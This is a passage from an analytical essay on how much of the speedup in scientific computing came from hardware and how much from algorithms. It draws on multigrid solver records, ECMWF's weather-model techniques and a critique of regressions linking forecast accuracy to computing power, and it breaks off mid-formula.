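On a parallel machine, each processor holds one block of the grid and exchanges the block's surface values with its neighbours before each pass. A block with 128 points per side has about 2.1 million points but fewer than 100,000 on its surface, so the exchange is small compared with the calculation. After five coarsenings the block has 64 points, 56 of them on the surface. On still coarser grids there are more processors than points, and most processors are idle.

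Every message also has a start-up delay, however little data it carries. If the delay is one microsecond, a B200 could do 40 million flops in that time, far more than any coarse grid requires. Full multigrid visits the coarse grids often because it runs a V-cycle at every level. With 1,024 points per side there are ten levels, and the ten V-cycles involve 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 grids, compared with ten for a single V-cycle. Adams and colleagues saw this as an advantage for a benchmark because it tests the network harder.

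Rüde's talk includes measurements of the effect from a 2016 study on JUQUEEN, a German supercomputer. The researchers solved the Stokes equations, which describe very slow viscous flow such as that of rock in Earth's mantle, and increased the problem size in proportion to the machine size.

| Nodes | Unknowns | Total time (seconds) | Time excluding the coarsest grid | Share spent on the coarsest grid |
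|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 686 | 679 | 1% |
| 320 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 742 | 710 | 4% |
| 20,480 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 776 | 682 | 12% |

The running time rose by only 13% when the machine and the problem both grew about 4,000-fold. Nearly all the increase came from the coarsest grid. This grid was unusually large because the code stopped coarsening at the mesh that described the shape of the domain, which grew from 9,000 unknowns to 41 million, and the code then had to solve the equations on it with an iterative method. Communication therefore reduced the hardware gain only slightly in this study, at least when the problem filled the machine.

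### Record-size multigrid runs

The largest run in Rüde's talk solved a system with 11 trillion unknowns on JUQUEEN in under 13 minutes. For Poisson's equation, a cube with that many unknowns would have about 22,000 points per side. In 2005, Rüde and his colleagues asked in a paper's title whether 17 billion unknowns was the largest finite-element system that could be solved, so their largest problem grew about 650-fold in 11 years.

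Memory limited the size of the JUQUEEN run. Storing one number per unknown took about 80 terabytes, and the machine had about 450. Storing even the seven coefficients per unknown that Poisson's equation needs on a cube would have taken 560 terabytes, so the code had to be matrix-free. The code also recomputed the right-hand side on the finest grid instead of storing it.

A 2022 study solved a Stokes problem with 3.6 trillion unknowns in about 90 seconds on 3,072 nodes of SuperMUC-NG, another German machine. That is 40 billion unknowns per second, compared with 14 billion on JUQUEEN, but the runs had different standards of accuracy. The JUQUEEN code repeated its cycles nine times, while the SuperMUC-NG code applied full multigrid once, with settings that required little computation. In a smaller test with those settings, the velocity error was about 1.5 times the error from the grid itself,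 and the pressure error was almost ten times the grid's.

Both runs predate the exascale machines in the earlier table, and neither is necessarily the current record. Researchers have also used multigrid at nearly this scale in geophysics. One study modelled flow in the whole mantle at a resolution finer than 1.5 km, with 1.6 trillion unknowns on 75,810 processor cores, to estimate how the flow raises and lowers Earth's surface.

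### How far running codes are from the theory

Rüde estimated the energy needed to solve a three-dimensional elliptic problem with each method, assuming one billionth of a joule per flop. For elimination, Rüde chose nested dissection, which uses a better ordering of the unknowns than banded elimination.

| Method | Flops for N unknowns | Energy, N = 10⁹ | Energy, N = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested dissection | N² | 278 kWh | 278 GWh |
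| Conjugate gradients | 100N^(4/3) | 28 Wh | 278 kWh |
| Full multigrid | 200N | 0.056 Wh | 56 Wh |
| Prototype multigrid code on JUQUEEN | – | 30 Wh | 27 kWh |

The assumed energy per flop is about right for sparse solvers. El Capitan draws 29.7 megawatts on Linpack, and if it draws the same on HPCG, each flop takes 1.7 billionths of a joule.

With a trillion unknowns, the real code needs about 480 times as much energy as the theoretical figure for full multigrid, partly because it was built for the Stokes equations, which take more work per unknown than the textbook problem. But the difference is nearly as large as that between conjugate gradients and multigrid at a billion unknowns, so a good implementation can matter as much as a better algorithm.

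Rüde makes the same point about Poisson's equation on a square. A 1982 analysis by Klaus Stüben and Ulrich Trottenberg found that full multigrid needs only 30 flops per unknown. With this method, a machine running at 10¹⁵ flops per second would solve for a billion unknowns in 30 microseconds. Rüde says that standard practice in 2025 is several orders of magnitude slower, and he asks whether the field needs a "failure analysis".

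Memory accounts for some of the shortfall. Twenty-five B200 chips have a combined peak of 10¹⁵ flops per second, and they would need 40 microseconds to read a billion values once. A code that passed over the grid five times, moving three numbers per point each time, would take 600 microseconds, 20 times Rüde's figure. That leaves at least another factor of ten or so for other causes, such as inefficient code and solvers that do unnecessary work.

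### Whether the two gains multiply

The total gain equals the hardware gain times the algorithmic gain if one measures them in sequence, changing either the machine or the algorithm first. Multiplying a hardware gain from Linpack by an algorithmic gain from flop counts is a mistake.

On a grid with 1,024 points per side, full multigrid takes 27 billion times fewer flops than banded elimination. If elimination performs about 100 times more flops per second, as the Linpack and HPCG scores suggest, multigrid is only about 260 million times faster. Multiplying the Linpack gain by 27 billion would then overstate the total progress by a factor of about 100.

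The algorithmic share also depends on whether the change of algorithm is measured on the new machine or the old one. If hardware doubled the speed of elimination 50 times between 1947 and 2022, and early machines ran both methods at the same rate, the share is 36% on the new machine and 44% on the old one.

The result depends on the grid size, as an example with two sparse solvers shows. Suppose an older machine sustains 10¹³ flops per second on such solvers and a newer one sustains 10¹⁶, roughly Frontier's HPCG score. Successive over-relaxation takes about (10/π)n⁴ ln n flops, and full multigrid takes 80n³.

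| Method and machine | n = 1,024 | n = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Over-relaxation, older machine | 2.4 seconds | 62 hours |
| Over-relaxation, newer machine | 2.4 milliseconds | 3.7 minutes |
| Full multigrid, older machine | 8.6 milliseconds | 35 seconds |
| Full multigrid, newer machine | 0.0086 milliseconds | 0.035 seconds |

With 1,024 points per side, the slow method on the fast machine finishes 3.5 times sooner than multigrid on the old machine. With 16,384 points per side (4.4 trillion unknowns), multigrid on the old machine finishes 6.3 times sooner. The two take the same time at about 3,100 points per side.

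On the larger grid, the gains multiply almost perfectly. The newer machine is 1,000 times faster and multigrid about 6,300 times faster, and together they cut 62 hours to 0.035 seconds. On the smaller grid, multigrid would take longer than the table shows. Its V-cycles involve 55 grids, and a one-microsecond exchange for each would take 55 microseconds in total, over six times as long as the arithmetic. The newer machine would then speed up multigrid only about 130-fold. Over-relaxation would also slow down, because each of its 2,260 passes needs an exchange. Multigrid's advantage would be about 280-fold on the older machine but only about 70-fold on the newer one.

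Sometimes a new machine increases the gain from an algorithm. Dongarra describes a method that solves Linpack's equations by doing the elimination with 16-bit numbers, which recent chips process much faster than 64-bit numbers, and then correcting the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit calculation. The method runs 9.6 times faster than standard Linpack on El Capitan and 16.3 times faster on ABCI 3.0, a Japanese machine. According to Tom's Hardware, it runs only 3.6 times faster on LineShine, which has no accelerators.

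This method would have been of little use on a machine that handled short and long numbers at the same speed. Dongarra traces the modern version to the Sony PlayStation, whose chip had a peak of 205 billion flops per second in 32-bit arithmetic and 15 billion in 64-bit. Numerical analysts such as James Wilkinson had already worked out error bounds for this kind of correction. That supports Hanson's idea that known methods become useful once suitable hardware exists, although here the chip's design mattered more than its size. Multigrid gains less from short numbers, because halving the length of each number only halves the memory traffic.

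A new machine can also reduce the algorithmic gain. According to Johnson, users fall back on simpler solvers because complicated algorithms work best on simple machines. The simpler solvers do a lot of arithmetic, which the new machines handle well, so a code can run "fast" in flops per second and still take longer to produce an answer. In the example above, over-relaxation on the larger grid takes 6,300 times as many flops as multigrid. If it ran ten times as many flops per second, it would look like a much better use of the machine but would still take 630 times as long.

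Johnson names no code that went backwards in this way, so it is hard to tell how often this happens or how long the setback lasts. Dongarra's history of linear algebra software suggests that recovery takes continual work. His community released new libraries for vector machines in the 1980s, for processors with fast local memory in the 1990s, for parallel machines in the 2000s and for graphics processors in the 2010s. Much of that work went into making familiar calculations run fast on each new kind of machine, which would not show up as algorithmic progress in flop counts.

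## How better algorithms made weather forecasts cheaper to compute

A weather model solves an elliptic equation at every time step, but the solve takes very little of the running time. ECMWF's model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), divides the atmosphere above each grid point into 137 layers and stores the wind, temperature and humidity in each, plus the pressure at the surface. At every step it computes how the wind carries these quantities and how pressure differences and the Earth's rotation accelerate the air. It then estimates the effects of processes too small for the grid, such as clouds, turbulence and sunlight, adds up the changes and advances the forecast by several minutes.

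In *The ECMWF model*, Wedi, Hamrud and Mozdzynski broke down the computing time for one step that includes radiation, in a test with a grid spacing of about 10 km. Radiation took 43% of the time, other small-scale processes 23% and transport by the wind 14%. The calculations in wave form, which include the elliptic solve, took about 10%. In practice ECMWF saves time by computing radiation less often and on a coarser grid, but this is not a pure algorithmic gain because it makes forecasts worse near coastlines.

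### The limit on the time step

Halving the horizontal grid spacing gives four times as many columns of air. It normally also requires time steps half as long, so the computation rises eightfold, or sixteenfold if the number of vertical layers doubles too.

The steps have to shrink for the same reason as in the flame simulations: an explicit method becomes unstable if a signal crosses more than about one grid cell in a step. The limit is

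Δt ≤ Δx/c

where Δt is the time step, Δx the grid spacing and c the speed of the fastest signal. The exact constant depends on the method. The fastest waves in the atmosphere travel at about the speed of sound, 340 metres per second, so a 9 km grid allows steps of about 26 seconds. In Malardel, Wedi and colleagues (2016), in *A new grid for the IFS*, ECMWF's 9 km model takes steps of 400 seconds, about 15 times longer. Most of the algorithmic progress in running forecasts comes from that difference.

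ECMWF made its grid about 12 times finer between 1987 and 2010, according to Wedi, Hamrud and Mozdzynski in *Nonhydrostatic modelling with IFS*. If computation grows with the cube of resolution, this takes about 1,700 times more computation. At a hundredfold per decade, ECMWF's computing power would have grown about 40,000-fold over the same 23 years. The rest of the increase went to more layers, more detailed physics, ensembles and the analysis of observations.

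### Semi-implicit time stepping

The waves that set the 26-second limit are mostly fast gravity waves, in which air rises and falls like the surface of the sea. They have little influence on the weather a few days ahead. In 1969 the Canadian meteorologist André Robert published a scheme that treats only the terms that produce these waves implicitly, using an average of their old and new values, and the rest explicitly.

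For a wave that oscillates at a rate ω, a typical explicit scheme is stable only if ωΔt is below about 1. Averaging the old and new values multiplies the wave at each step by

(1 + iωΔt/2) ÷ (1 − iωΔt/2)

where i is the square root of −1. The top and bottom have the same magnitude, so the wave neither grows nor shrinks, however long the step. The scheme does slow the wave down, though. With a 400-second step, a gravity wave 200 km long that should travel at 340 metres per second moves at only about half that speed. Forecasters can accept this error because these waves matter so little.

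As with the implicit steps proposed for ITER, the model has to compute all the new values together, which it does by solving an elliptic equation. This equation is easier to solve than Poisson's equation because it has an extra term containing the unknown itself, which limits how far away points can be and still affect each other much. In 400 seconds the fastest wave travels 136 km, or about 15 grid points, so each point depends very little on points much farther away than that.

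The IFS solves this equation in much the same way as Hockney's Fourier solver handled the cube. It writes each field as a sum of spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere, and solves for each one separately. According to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2015), the equation for a harmonic of wavenumber n is

(I + n(n+1)Γ/a²) D = known values

D is the rate at which air spreads out horizontally in each layer, a is the Earth's radius, I is the identity matrix, and Γ is a matrix that links the layers and grows with the square of the time step. The remaining system is small, with one unknown per layer. In the breakdown by Wedi and colleagues, solving these systems took about 2% of the computation in a step.

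ECMWF has used semi-implicit stepping since it began daily forecasts in 1979. With this method, the fast waves no longer limit the time step, and the wind sets the stability limit instead. A strong jet stream blows at about 100 metres per second, so the limit on a 9 km grid rises from 26 to 90 seconds, a factor of 3.4. This is a rough estimate of the gain, not a timed comparison between two versions of a model.

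### Semi-Lagrangian advection

The next limit comes from the wind. An Eulerian model computes how much the passing air changes the values at fixed points. A semi-Lagrangian model instead works out where the air arriving at each grid point was one time step earlier and uses the old value there. For example, air moving at 50 metres per second travels 20 km in a 400-second time step, or 2.2 cells of a 9 km grid, so it started between the second and third points upwind. The simplest version adds 78% of the old value at the second point to 22% of the old value at the third.

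An average of two existing values can't be larger than both of them, so errors do not grow, however far the air has travelled. But averaging blurs small features (Diamantakis 2026, ECMWF course slides), so operational models interpolate from more points.

Robert showed in 1981 and 1982 that combining the semi-Lagrangian method with semi-implicit time stepping was efficient, and ECMWF adopted the combination in 1991. The new version of its model took 15-minute steps, five times longer than an Eulerian model of similar resolution could take (Machenhauer 1994, in *MPI Workshop on Semi-Lagrangian Methods*). Overall efficiency rose only about fourfold, because finding each air parcel's starting point and interpolating there adds work to each step. Ritchie put this overhead at less than 30% of the computation per step in a coarser global model, where the time step could be lengthened from about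 10 minutes to 30.

These longer steps caused little or no loss of accuracy. In one test in Machenhauer's volume, Harold Ritchie of Canada's weather service simulated a smooth hill moving once around the globe in 20 days, after which it should return unchanged. For a hill 2,500 km wide, the Eulerian model with 1.5-hour steps ended with an error of 48%, while two semi-Lagrangian versions with 6-hour steps had errors of 15% and 10%. Workshop participants concluded that the two methods were almost equally accurate in full weather forecasts. The main weakness of the semi-Lagrangian method was that it did not exactly conserve the total mass of air, which matters more in long climate simulations than in a ten-day forecast.

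The gain from semi-Lagrangian schemes grows with resolution, though it varies between models. The Eulerian time step has to shrink in proportion to the grid spacing, but the semi-Lagrangian step can shrink more slowly and stay accurate. ECMWF's step fell only from 900 seconds in 1991 to 600 seconds for the 16 km model it ran before 2016, while the resolution rose sixfold. A switch from three time levels to two in the late 1990s helped, because the two-level scheme can take longer steps for the same accuracy. Its first version produced noisy forecasts between December 1996 and April 1998, and *The development and testing of a new two-time-level semi-Lagrangian scheme (SETTLS)* (1999) presents the correction. A regional model at DMI, the Danish weather service, gained less, with steps of 12 minutes instead of 4 on a grid of about 47 km.

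ECMWF adopted semi-Lagrangian advection in 1991 because it was short of compute for its planned upgrade, even though it had one of the larger computers in the world. This fits the binding-constraint version of the scarcity hypothesis well. The plan for 1989 to 1992 was to double the horizontal resolution and raise the number of layers from 19 to 31, which by the simple rule takes about 13 times more computation. ECMWF writes that the expected computers clearly could not provide this without major gains in efficiency. Semi-Lagrangian advection gave a factor of 4 and a thinned-out grid, described below, another 1.25, for a total of 5. Algorithms therefore supplied at least 62% of the upgrade on a logarithmic scale.

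However, the method was about ten years old by then. The shortage prompted ECMWF to develop a known idea and put it into use, and Hanson's account of methods that are worthwhile only on larger problems fits this almost as well.

### The spectral transform and its fast version

ECMWF switched from a grid-point model to a spectral one in April 1983. A spectral model stores fields as sums of spherical harmonics up to a maximum wavenumber, which is 213 in a model labelled T213. The slope of each harmonic has an exact formula, so the model can compute pressure and temperature gradients far more accurately than by subtracting neighbouring grid values. The elliptic solve also takes little computation, as described above.

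To find how wind carries heat, the model has to multiply the wind by the temperature gradient. Both are sums of waves, so multiplying them directly produces a contribution from every compatible pair of waves, and the work grows as N⁵. In 1970 Steven Orszag, and separately Erik Eliasen and his colleagues, proposed converting the waves to grid values, multiplying point by point, and converting back, so that the work grows as N³. Ignoring constant factors, the speedup is N², or about 1.6 million at T1279. Like the 16.8 million for Poisson's equation, this figure uses a baseline that nobody would have run at that size. ECMWF actually replaced a grid-point model, and the gain over that model was mostly in accuracy, which is hard to express as a speedup.

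Each conversion has two stages. A fast Fourier transform along every circle of latitude takes work proportional to N² log N in total. A Legendre transform then combines values from different latitudes. For each of about N east–west wavenumbers, it computes up to N sums over about N latitudes, so its work grows as N³, while the number of grid points grows only as N². Going from T1279 to T7999 multiplies the Legendre work per step by about 240 and the grid-point work by about 40.

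The fast Legendre transform avoids most of this growth. For each east–west wavenumber, the numbers in the sums form a large table, and many blocks of that table can be closely approximated using only a few of their columns. The model compresses the table once, before the forecast starts, and uses the compressed version at every step. In *A Fast Spherical Harmonics Transform for Global NWP and Climate Models*, Wedi, Hamrud and Mozdzynski (2013) report that the work can then grow roughly as N² log N, and that the version they built into the IFS is accurate and cost-effective.

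So far the fast version has mattered mainly for experiments. Wedi and colleagues found that careful programming hid the N³ growth up to about T2047, finer than ECMWF's operational T1279. In an early test at T3999, preparing the compressed tables took about 20 minutes and the result was slightly less accurate. The fast transform also does not reduce communication. Each conversion has to move data between distant processors, which took half of the transform time at T2047, so reducing only the arithmetic can at most double the speed of the transforms at that resolution.

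### Fewer grid points

On a regular latitude–longitude grid, every circle of latitude has the same number of points, so they crowd together near the poles. A grid with 2,560 circles of 5,120 points each has about 13 million points. Points on the circles nearest the poles are about 7 metres apart, while neighbouring circles are 8 km apart. An explicit model without special treatment at the poles would need time steps of about 0.02 seconds.

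The reduced grid, which ECMWF introduced with the 1991 upgrade, uses fewer points on latitude circles nearer the poles so that the spacing stays roughly constant. It removes about 30% of the points without a significant loss of accuracy. ECMWF puts the efficiency gain at about 25%, counted here as a factor of 1.25.

In 2016 ECMWF cut the number of grid points further, from 8.5 million to about 6.5 million, by switching to an octahedral grid. This saved 22% of the total computation time, a speedup of 1.28 times, according to Malardel and colleagues. On this grid, the circle of latitude nearest each pole has 20 points, and each circle towards the equator has four more than the one before. Earlier grids could not use this pattern because the Fourier transform software accepted only numbers of points with no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5.

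The same upgrade raised the number of grid points per shortest wave from two to four. When a model multiplies two short waves, the product contains even shorter waves. With only two points per shortest wave, these appear on the grid as longer waves, an error called aliasing, and the old model needed filters that took a lot of computation to control it. ECMWF says that the new grid gives more accurate forecasts for the same computation. The upgrade refined the grid from 16 km to 9 km, which should take 5.6 times as much computation under the simple rule. The number of points rose 3.1-fold and the number of steps 1.5-fold, for a combined increase of 4.6-fold, while the number of waves stayed the same.

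### Single precision

Single-precision numbers take up 32 bits, half as many as double-precision numbers. On 11 May 2021 ECMWF moved many of its forecast calculations to single precision, which freed about 40% of the computing power, according to its *Forecast upgrade innovates on single precision and ensemble resolution*. This cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 1.67, with no overall effect on forecast quality. Most calculations do not need the extra digits because the grid and the small-scale physics introduce much larger errors than rounding does. Düben, Diamantakis and colleagues (2018), in *Progress in using single precision in the IFS*, credit the research to the University of Oxford and Météo-France as well as ECMWF.

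ECMWF immediately used most of the freed computing time to improve its forecasts, raising the number of layers in its ensemble from 91 to 137. Rodwell, Diamantakis and colleagues note in *IFS upgrade provides more skilful ensemble forecasts* that the upgrade did not change data assimilation, the step that combines observations with an earlier forecast.

Single precision is an algorithmic gain by the definition used here, because it lets the same machine compute the forecast in less time. But the gain depends on the machine. The Cray-1A of 1978 did floating-point arithmetic only in 64 bits, so shorter numbers would not have made its arithmetic faster. On recent processors, where ECMWF finds memory access to be the main limit, single precision halves the memory traffic.

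### The combined gain for a 9 km forecast

The table combines these savings for ECMWF's 9 km forecast of 2021, compared with an explicit Eulerian model on a full grid in double precision. The comparison assumes that the older model would have used a filter to avoid tiny time steps near the poles. The semi-Lagrangian factor is the ratio of a 400-second time step to a 90-second one, divided by 1.3 for the extra work per step. The table has no row for the spectral transform because it mainly improved accuracy over a grid-point model.

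| Method | In use at ECMWF | Gain | Basis | Grows with resolution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-implicit stepping | 1979 | 3.4 | Stability limits | No |
| Semi-Lagrangian advection | 1991 | 3.4 | Step lengths and overhead | Yes |
| Reduced grid | 1991 | 1.25 | ECMWF | Hardly |
| Octahedral grid | 2016 | 1.28 | Malardel and colleagues | Hardly |
| Single precision | 2021 | 1.67 | ECMWF | No |
| All five | | 31 | Product | |

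The first two methods depend on each other, so their combined 15-fold longer step is more meaningful than either factor alone. Semi-Lagrangian advection would bring almost no gain in a fully explicit model, because gravity waves would still limit the time step to 26 seconds, and without it, wind speed would limit the step in a semi-implicit model. The 15-fold figure is at the top of the range that Wedi and colleagues give from a large set of climate simulations, in which the IFS took steps 10 to 15 times longer than leading models of another type at equivalent resolution. The product of 31 probably overstates the saving on parts such as radiation, which the model already computes less often than once a step.

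The two grid savings do not overlap, because Malardel and colleagues measured the octahedral grid against the reduced one. The estimate depends more on the Eulerian time step used as the baseline. A spectral model needs shorter Eulerian steps than the simple limit suggests, because it represents short waves more accurately and those waves are the first to become unstable. Scaling from the 3-minute Eulerian step at T213 gives a step of 30 seconds at T1279, instead of 90 seconds. The semi-Lagrangian gain would then be about 10, and the product of all the gains about 90.

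The rated speed of ECMWF's computers rose by a factor of about 49 million from the Cray-1A of 1978 to the two Cray clusters that ran the forecasts in 2021. The algorithmic gain over the same years was a factor of about 9, or 27 with the shorter Eulerian step. This excludes the gain from semi-implicit stepping, which ECMWF's first operational model already used.

| Algorithms counted | Algorithmic gain | Algorithmic share |
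|---|---|---|
| Introduced after 1979 | 9 | 11% |
| Introduced after 1979, shorter Eulerian step | 27 | 16% |
| All five | 31 | 16% |
| All five, shorter Eulerian step | 90 | 20% |

Rated speeds overstate the hardware gain for weather codes, as they do for multigrid. *Exascale Computing and Data Handling* (Govett, Bah and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 report that most weather and climate models use less than 5% of a processor's peak speed. If weather codes ran at a third of peak on the Cray-1A and 5% on the 2021 machines, the hardware gain falls to a factor of about 7 million, which raises the first share in the table only from 11% to 12%.

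These shares are much lower than the 44% for Poisson's equation on a 64-point cube. Banded elimination left later Poisson solvers room for a huge gain, but even a crude weather model does work per step roughly in proportion to the number of grid points. Later models could save computing time only by taking fewer steps, using fewer points or making each calculation faster. Algorithms therefore accounted for little of the cut in forecast cost in a field whose machines improved very quickly, as the slow-growth version of the scarcity hypothesis predicts. The result counts against Hanson's expectation that algorithmic gains would roughly match hardware gains. However, it covers only the cost of running a given forecast, and many of ECMWF's other improvements made forecasts more accurate instead of cheaper.

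### Kilometre-scale models and graphics processors

Weather and climate centres now aim for global models with 1 to 3 km spacing, according to Govett and colleagues. At this scale, a model can begin to simulate large storm clouds directly instead of estimating their average effect. By the simple rule, going from 9 km to 3 km multiplies the computation by 27, and going from 9 km to 1 km multiplies it by 729. ECMWF's computers have grown at a rate of sevenfold per decade since 2016. At that rate, reaching 3 km would take about 17 years and reaching 1 km about 34 years without further algorithmic gains.

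Some of these gains also shrink at finer grid spacings. The IFS has assumed that the pressure at any point equals the weight of the air above it. This becomes inaccurate at grid spacings finer than about 10 km, where strong vertical motions matter. Wedi and colleagues found that a version without this assumption took about three times as much computation at T3999, or 5 km, partly because it has to repeat calculations within each step to stay stable. They did not settle whether the model could keep its long time step once it resolved clouds, which change quickly.

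The spectral method also requires distant processors to exchange data, which is another reason to reconsider it. Malardel and colleagues describe an alternative under development at ECMWF, a finite-volume scheme that computes gradients from neighbouring points only. It sends data over shorter distances, but its accuracy depends more on the shape of the grid. ECMWF has not given up the spectral method. Course slides by Mueller (2026) still show the IFS converting between grid points and waves at each step, with semi-Lagrangian advection on the grid and the semi-implicit solve in wave form.

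Moving a model to graphics processors is mainly a hardware gain, because the processors solve the same equations on the same grid faster. According to Govett and colleagues, most of the work so far has adapted existing codes, although some groups have rewritten large parts of their models. The Met Office has been redesigning its whole forecasting system for a new generation of supercomputers, and ECMWF began a ten-year programme in 2013 to prepare its software for them. A rewrite that only makes fuller use of the processors does not change the algorithm. Replacing the spectral transform with a local scheme would change the algorithm, but its advantage would come from the new machines, on which moving data is slow compared with arithmetic.

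ECMWF's plan to refine its ensemble on the Atos computer relied on both faster hardware and better algorithms. By 2022 the centre planned to halve the ensemble's grid spacing to 9 km, according to ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 173* (2022). If the time step shrinks as gradually as it did in 2016, the finer grid needs about 1.6 times as many steps, so the computation rises about 6.5-fold, instead of the eightfold rise that would come from halving the time step too. The expected fivefold gain in sustained speed would cover about 86% of the 6.5-fold increase on a logarithmic scale. Semi-Lagrangian advection keeps that increase smaller by allowing longer time steps.

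## How much of the gain in forecast accuracy came from computing power

By 2021 better algorithms had cut the computation in ECMWF's 9 km forecast about 31-fold, and the centre used the saving, and each new computer, to make forecasts more accurate. How much of the improvement in accuracy came from computing power is harder to establish than the amount of computation a forecast needs, because the observations used in forecasts improved over the same decades.

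### The record of forecast skill

Forecasters usually score a global forecast on the 500 hPa height, the altitude (around 5 km) at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. Its highs and lows trace the large-scale flow of air. Forecasters subtract the normal height for each place and time of year from both the forecast and the later estimate of what happened, then correlate the two resulting maps. This score, the anomaly correlation, is 100% if the patterns match and zero if they are unrelated. Without the subtraction, a forecast would get credit for showing that the poles are colder than the tropics.

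Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, count a forecast as useful if its skill is above 60% and as highly accurate if it is above 80%. By this measure, forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as good as a five-day forecast in 2005. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) reports that a one-week forecast in 2020 was about as good as a typical three-day forecast in 1980.

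Forecasting centres also report root-mean-square error in metres, because a forecast in which every anomaly is half its true size still gets an anomaly correlation of 100%. Simmons and Hollingsworth (2001), in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, found that over four years ECMWF's one-day error fell from 13.4 to 9.1 metres in the northern hemisphere and from 19.7 to 10.7 metres in the southern. In the early 1980s, a three-day forecast for the southern hemisphere was only a little better than a five-day forecast for the northern. By 2001, forecasts for the two hemispheres were almost equally accurate.

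ECMWF's rated computing speed grew about a hundredfold per decade from 1978 to 2016. If faster computers had produced all of the gain in forecast accuracy, each tenfold increase in speed would have added about half a day of lead time. That is roughly an upper limit, since observations and methods must have contributed something.

### Regressing forecast errors on computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure the contribution of computing power in five domains: chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. For weather, they used data from NOAA, the agency that runs the US weather service, to compare the capacity of its computers with the average error of its forecasts of maximum and minimum temperature three to seven days ahead. The three-day error fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.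 NOAA's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

For the three-day forecasts, the line that fits best is

error = 5.00 − 0.33 × log₁₀(computing power)

with computing power apparently in billions of flops per second. The IBM 360/195 that the US service had in 1973 ran at about 10 million flops per second, for which the formula gives 5.7 degrees, close to the real error at the time. Every tenfold increase in computing power goes with an error about a third of a degree smaller.

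The table gives the same estimate for the other lead times. R² is the fraction of the variation in the error that the fitted line accounts for. The last two columns come from a second, stricter test that relates changes in the error to changes in computing power.

| Days ahead | Fall in error per tenfold increase (°F) | R² | Fall in error, changes only (°F) | R², changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
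| 3 | 0.33 | 94% | 0.21 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 90% | 0.09 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 92% | 0.10 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.36 | 76% | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| 7 | 0.30 | 73% | 0.17 | 3% |

Thompson and colleagues read R² as the share of the improvement that computing power explains. That share is 73% to 94% for weather, compared with 49% for Go, 85% for oil exploration, 87% for protein folding and 88% for chess, so their overall range is 49% to 94%. Some of these figures rest on little data. The protein figure uses five models, because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers the researchers checked reported computing power. The oil figure covers only BP, since the data for three other companies were too sparse or erratic.

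In all five domains, performance improved by a roughly equal amount each time computing power grew by the same factor. In chess and Go, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with about 240 extra rating points. For weather, a log-log version of the regression gives an 8% cut in the three-day error for each tenfold increase. At that rate, halving the error would take about 300 million times more computing power, so only exponential growth in hardware could have kept forecasts improving steadily.

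Thompson and colleagues give two reasons for treating the link between computing power and forecast accuracy as causal, not just a correlation. First, before buying a computer, NOAA tests whether a larger calculation would help, for example by letting a model that has to finish in one hour run for two, and the results inform the funding decision. Second, the agencies and companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines, which they would hardly have done if the machines made no difference. Thompson told Adam Zewe of MIT News, in *Q&A* (2022), that when NOAA installed a much bigger computer all at once, "performance really jumps."

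The NOAA tests are good evidence that more computing power improves forecasts, because they hold the observations fixed. However, the 73% to 94% estimate comes from the regression, not the tests.

### What the regression can't separate

Computing power at NOAA grew so steadily that the calendar year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in its logarithm. A regression of forecast errors on the year would therefore fit almost as well as one on computing power, and so would a regression on anything else that grew smoothly, such as the volume of satellite data. A regression on computing power should have a high R² whether computing power or satellites caused the improvement.

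Thompson and colleagues leave labour and other capital out of the regression because, they argue, these changed little. NOAA's staff fell from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015. But satellites are also capital, and the observing system changed enormously between 1972 and 2017. When a regression omits something that grew alongside computing power, the estimated effect of computing power includes the effect of the omitted factor.

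The stricter test deals with part of this problem by checking whether the error fell more in the intervals when computing power rose more. The result is statistically significant only for three-day forecasts. The effects at the other four lead times are small and could easily be noise, which doesn't fit well with Thompson's remark about jumps.

The same test gives a rough estimate of computing power's share of the gain. If the 22 observations span 1972 to 2017, computing power rose by a factor of about 2.4 between consecutive observations. The test also estimates how much the error would have fallen in each interval if computing power had not grown. On these figures, computing power accounts for about 70% of the gain at three days and about 30% at four and five days. The margins of error are wide, but the estimates are well below 94%, 90% and 92%.

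Thompson and colleagues point out that the test is harsh, because it requires a new computer to improve forecasts immediately, when modellers may need years to make full use of it. The weather also adds noise. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues, 2013) describes more than three years after 2009 in which ECMWF's score for the northern hemisphere stayed flat, although the centre had introduced several upgrades that improved forecasts in trials. Fluctuations that large could easily hide a real effect from one observation to the next. The test therefore weakens the case for the high shares but doesn't show that the true shares are low.

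The regression also can't separate hardware from algorithms. Thompson and colleagues say that their estimate for computing power implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it, and Thompson told Zewe that users have to keep redesigning their algorithms as computers grow. So if a method is useful only on a bigger machine, the regression counts its benefit as a gain from computing power.

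Their chess regression attributes 88% of the improvement to computing power and 12% to everything else. Yet they also cite a study which found that a modern chess program on an ordinary 100 MHz PC from 1994 would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him, was a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions per second. Better software could evidently replace a great deal of hardware, but the two improved over the same years, so the regression attributes little of the improvement to software.

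### Forecasts from a frozen system

A cleaner way to isolate the effect of observations is to make forecasts for every day of the past few decades with one fixed version of the forecasting system. Because the model, grid and assimilation method stay the same, any trend in accuracy comes from changes in the observations or in how predictable the weather was. ECMWF has such a set of forecasts from ERA-Interim, a reanalysis, meaning a reconstruction of past weather by one fixed system.

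Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, compared these with the centre's operational forecasts over 30 years. To split the remaining gain between the model and the starting state, they used a simple law for how errors grow. In its usual form it is

dE/dt = (αE + S)(1 − E/E∞)

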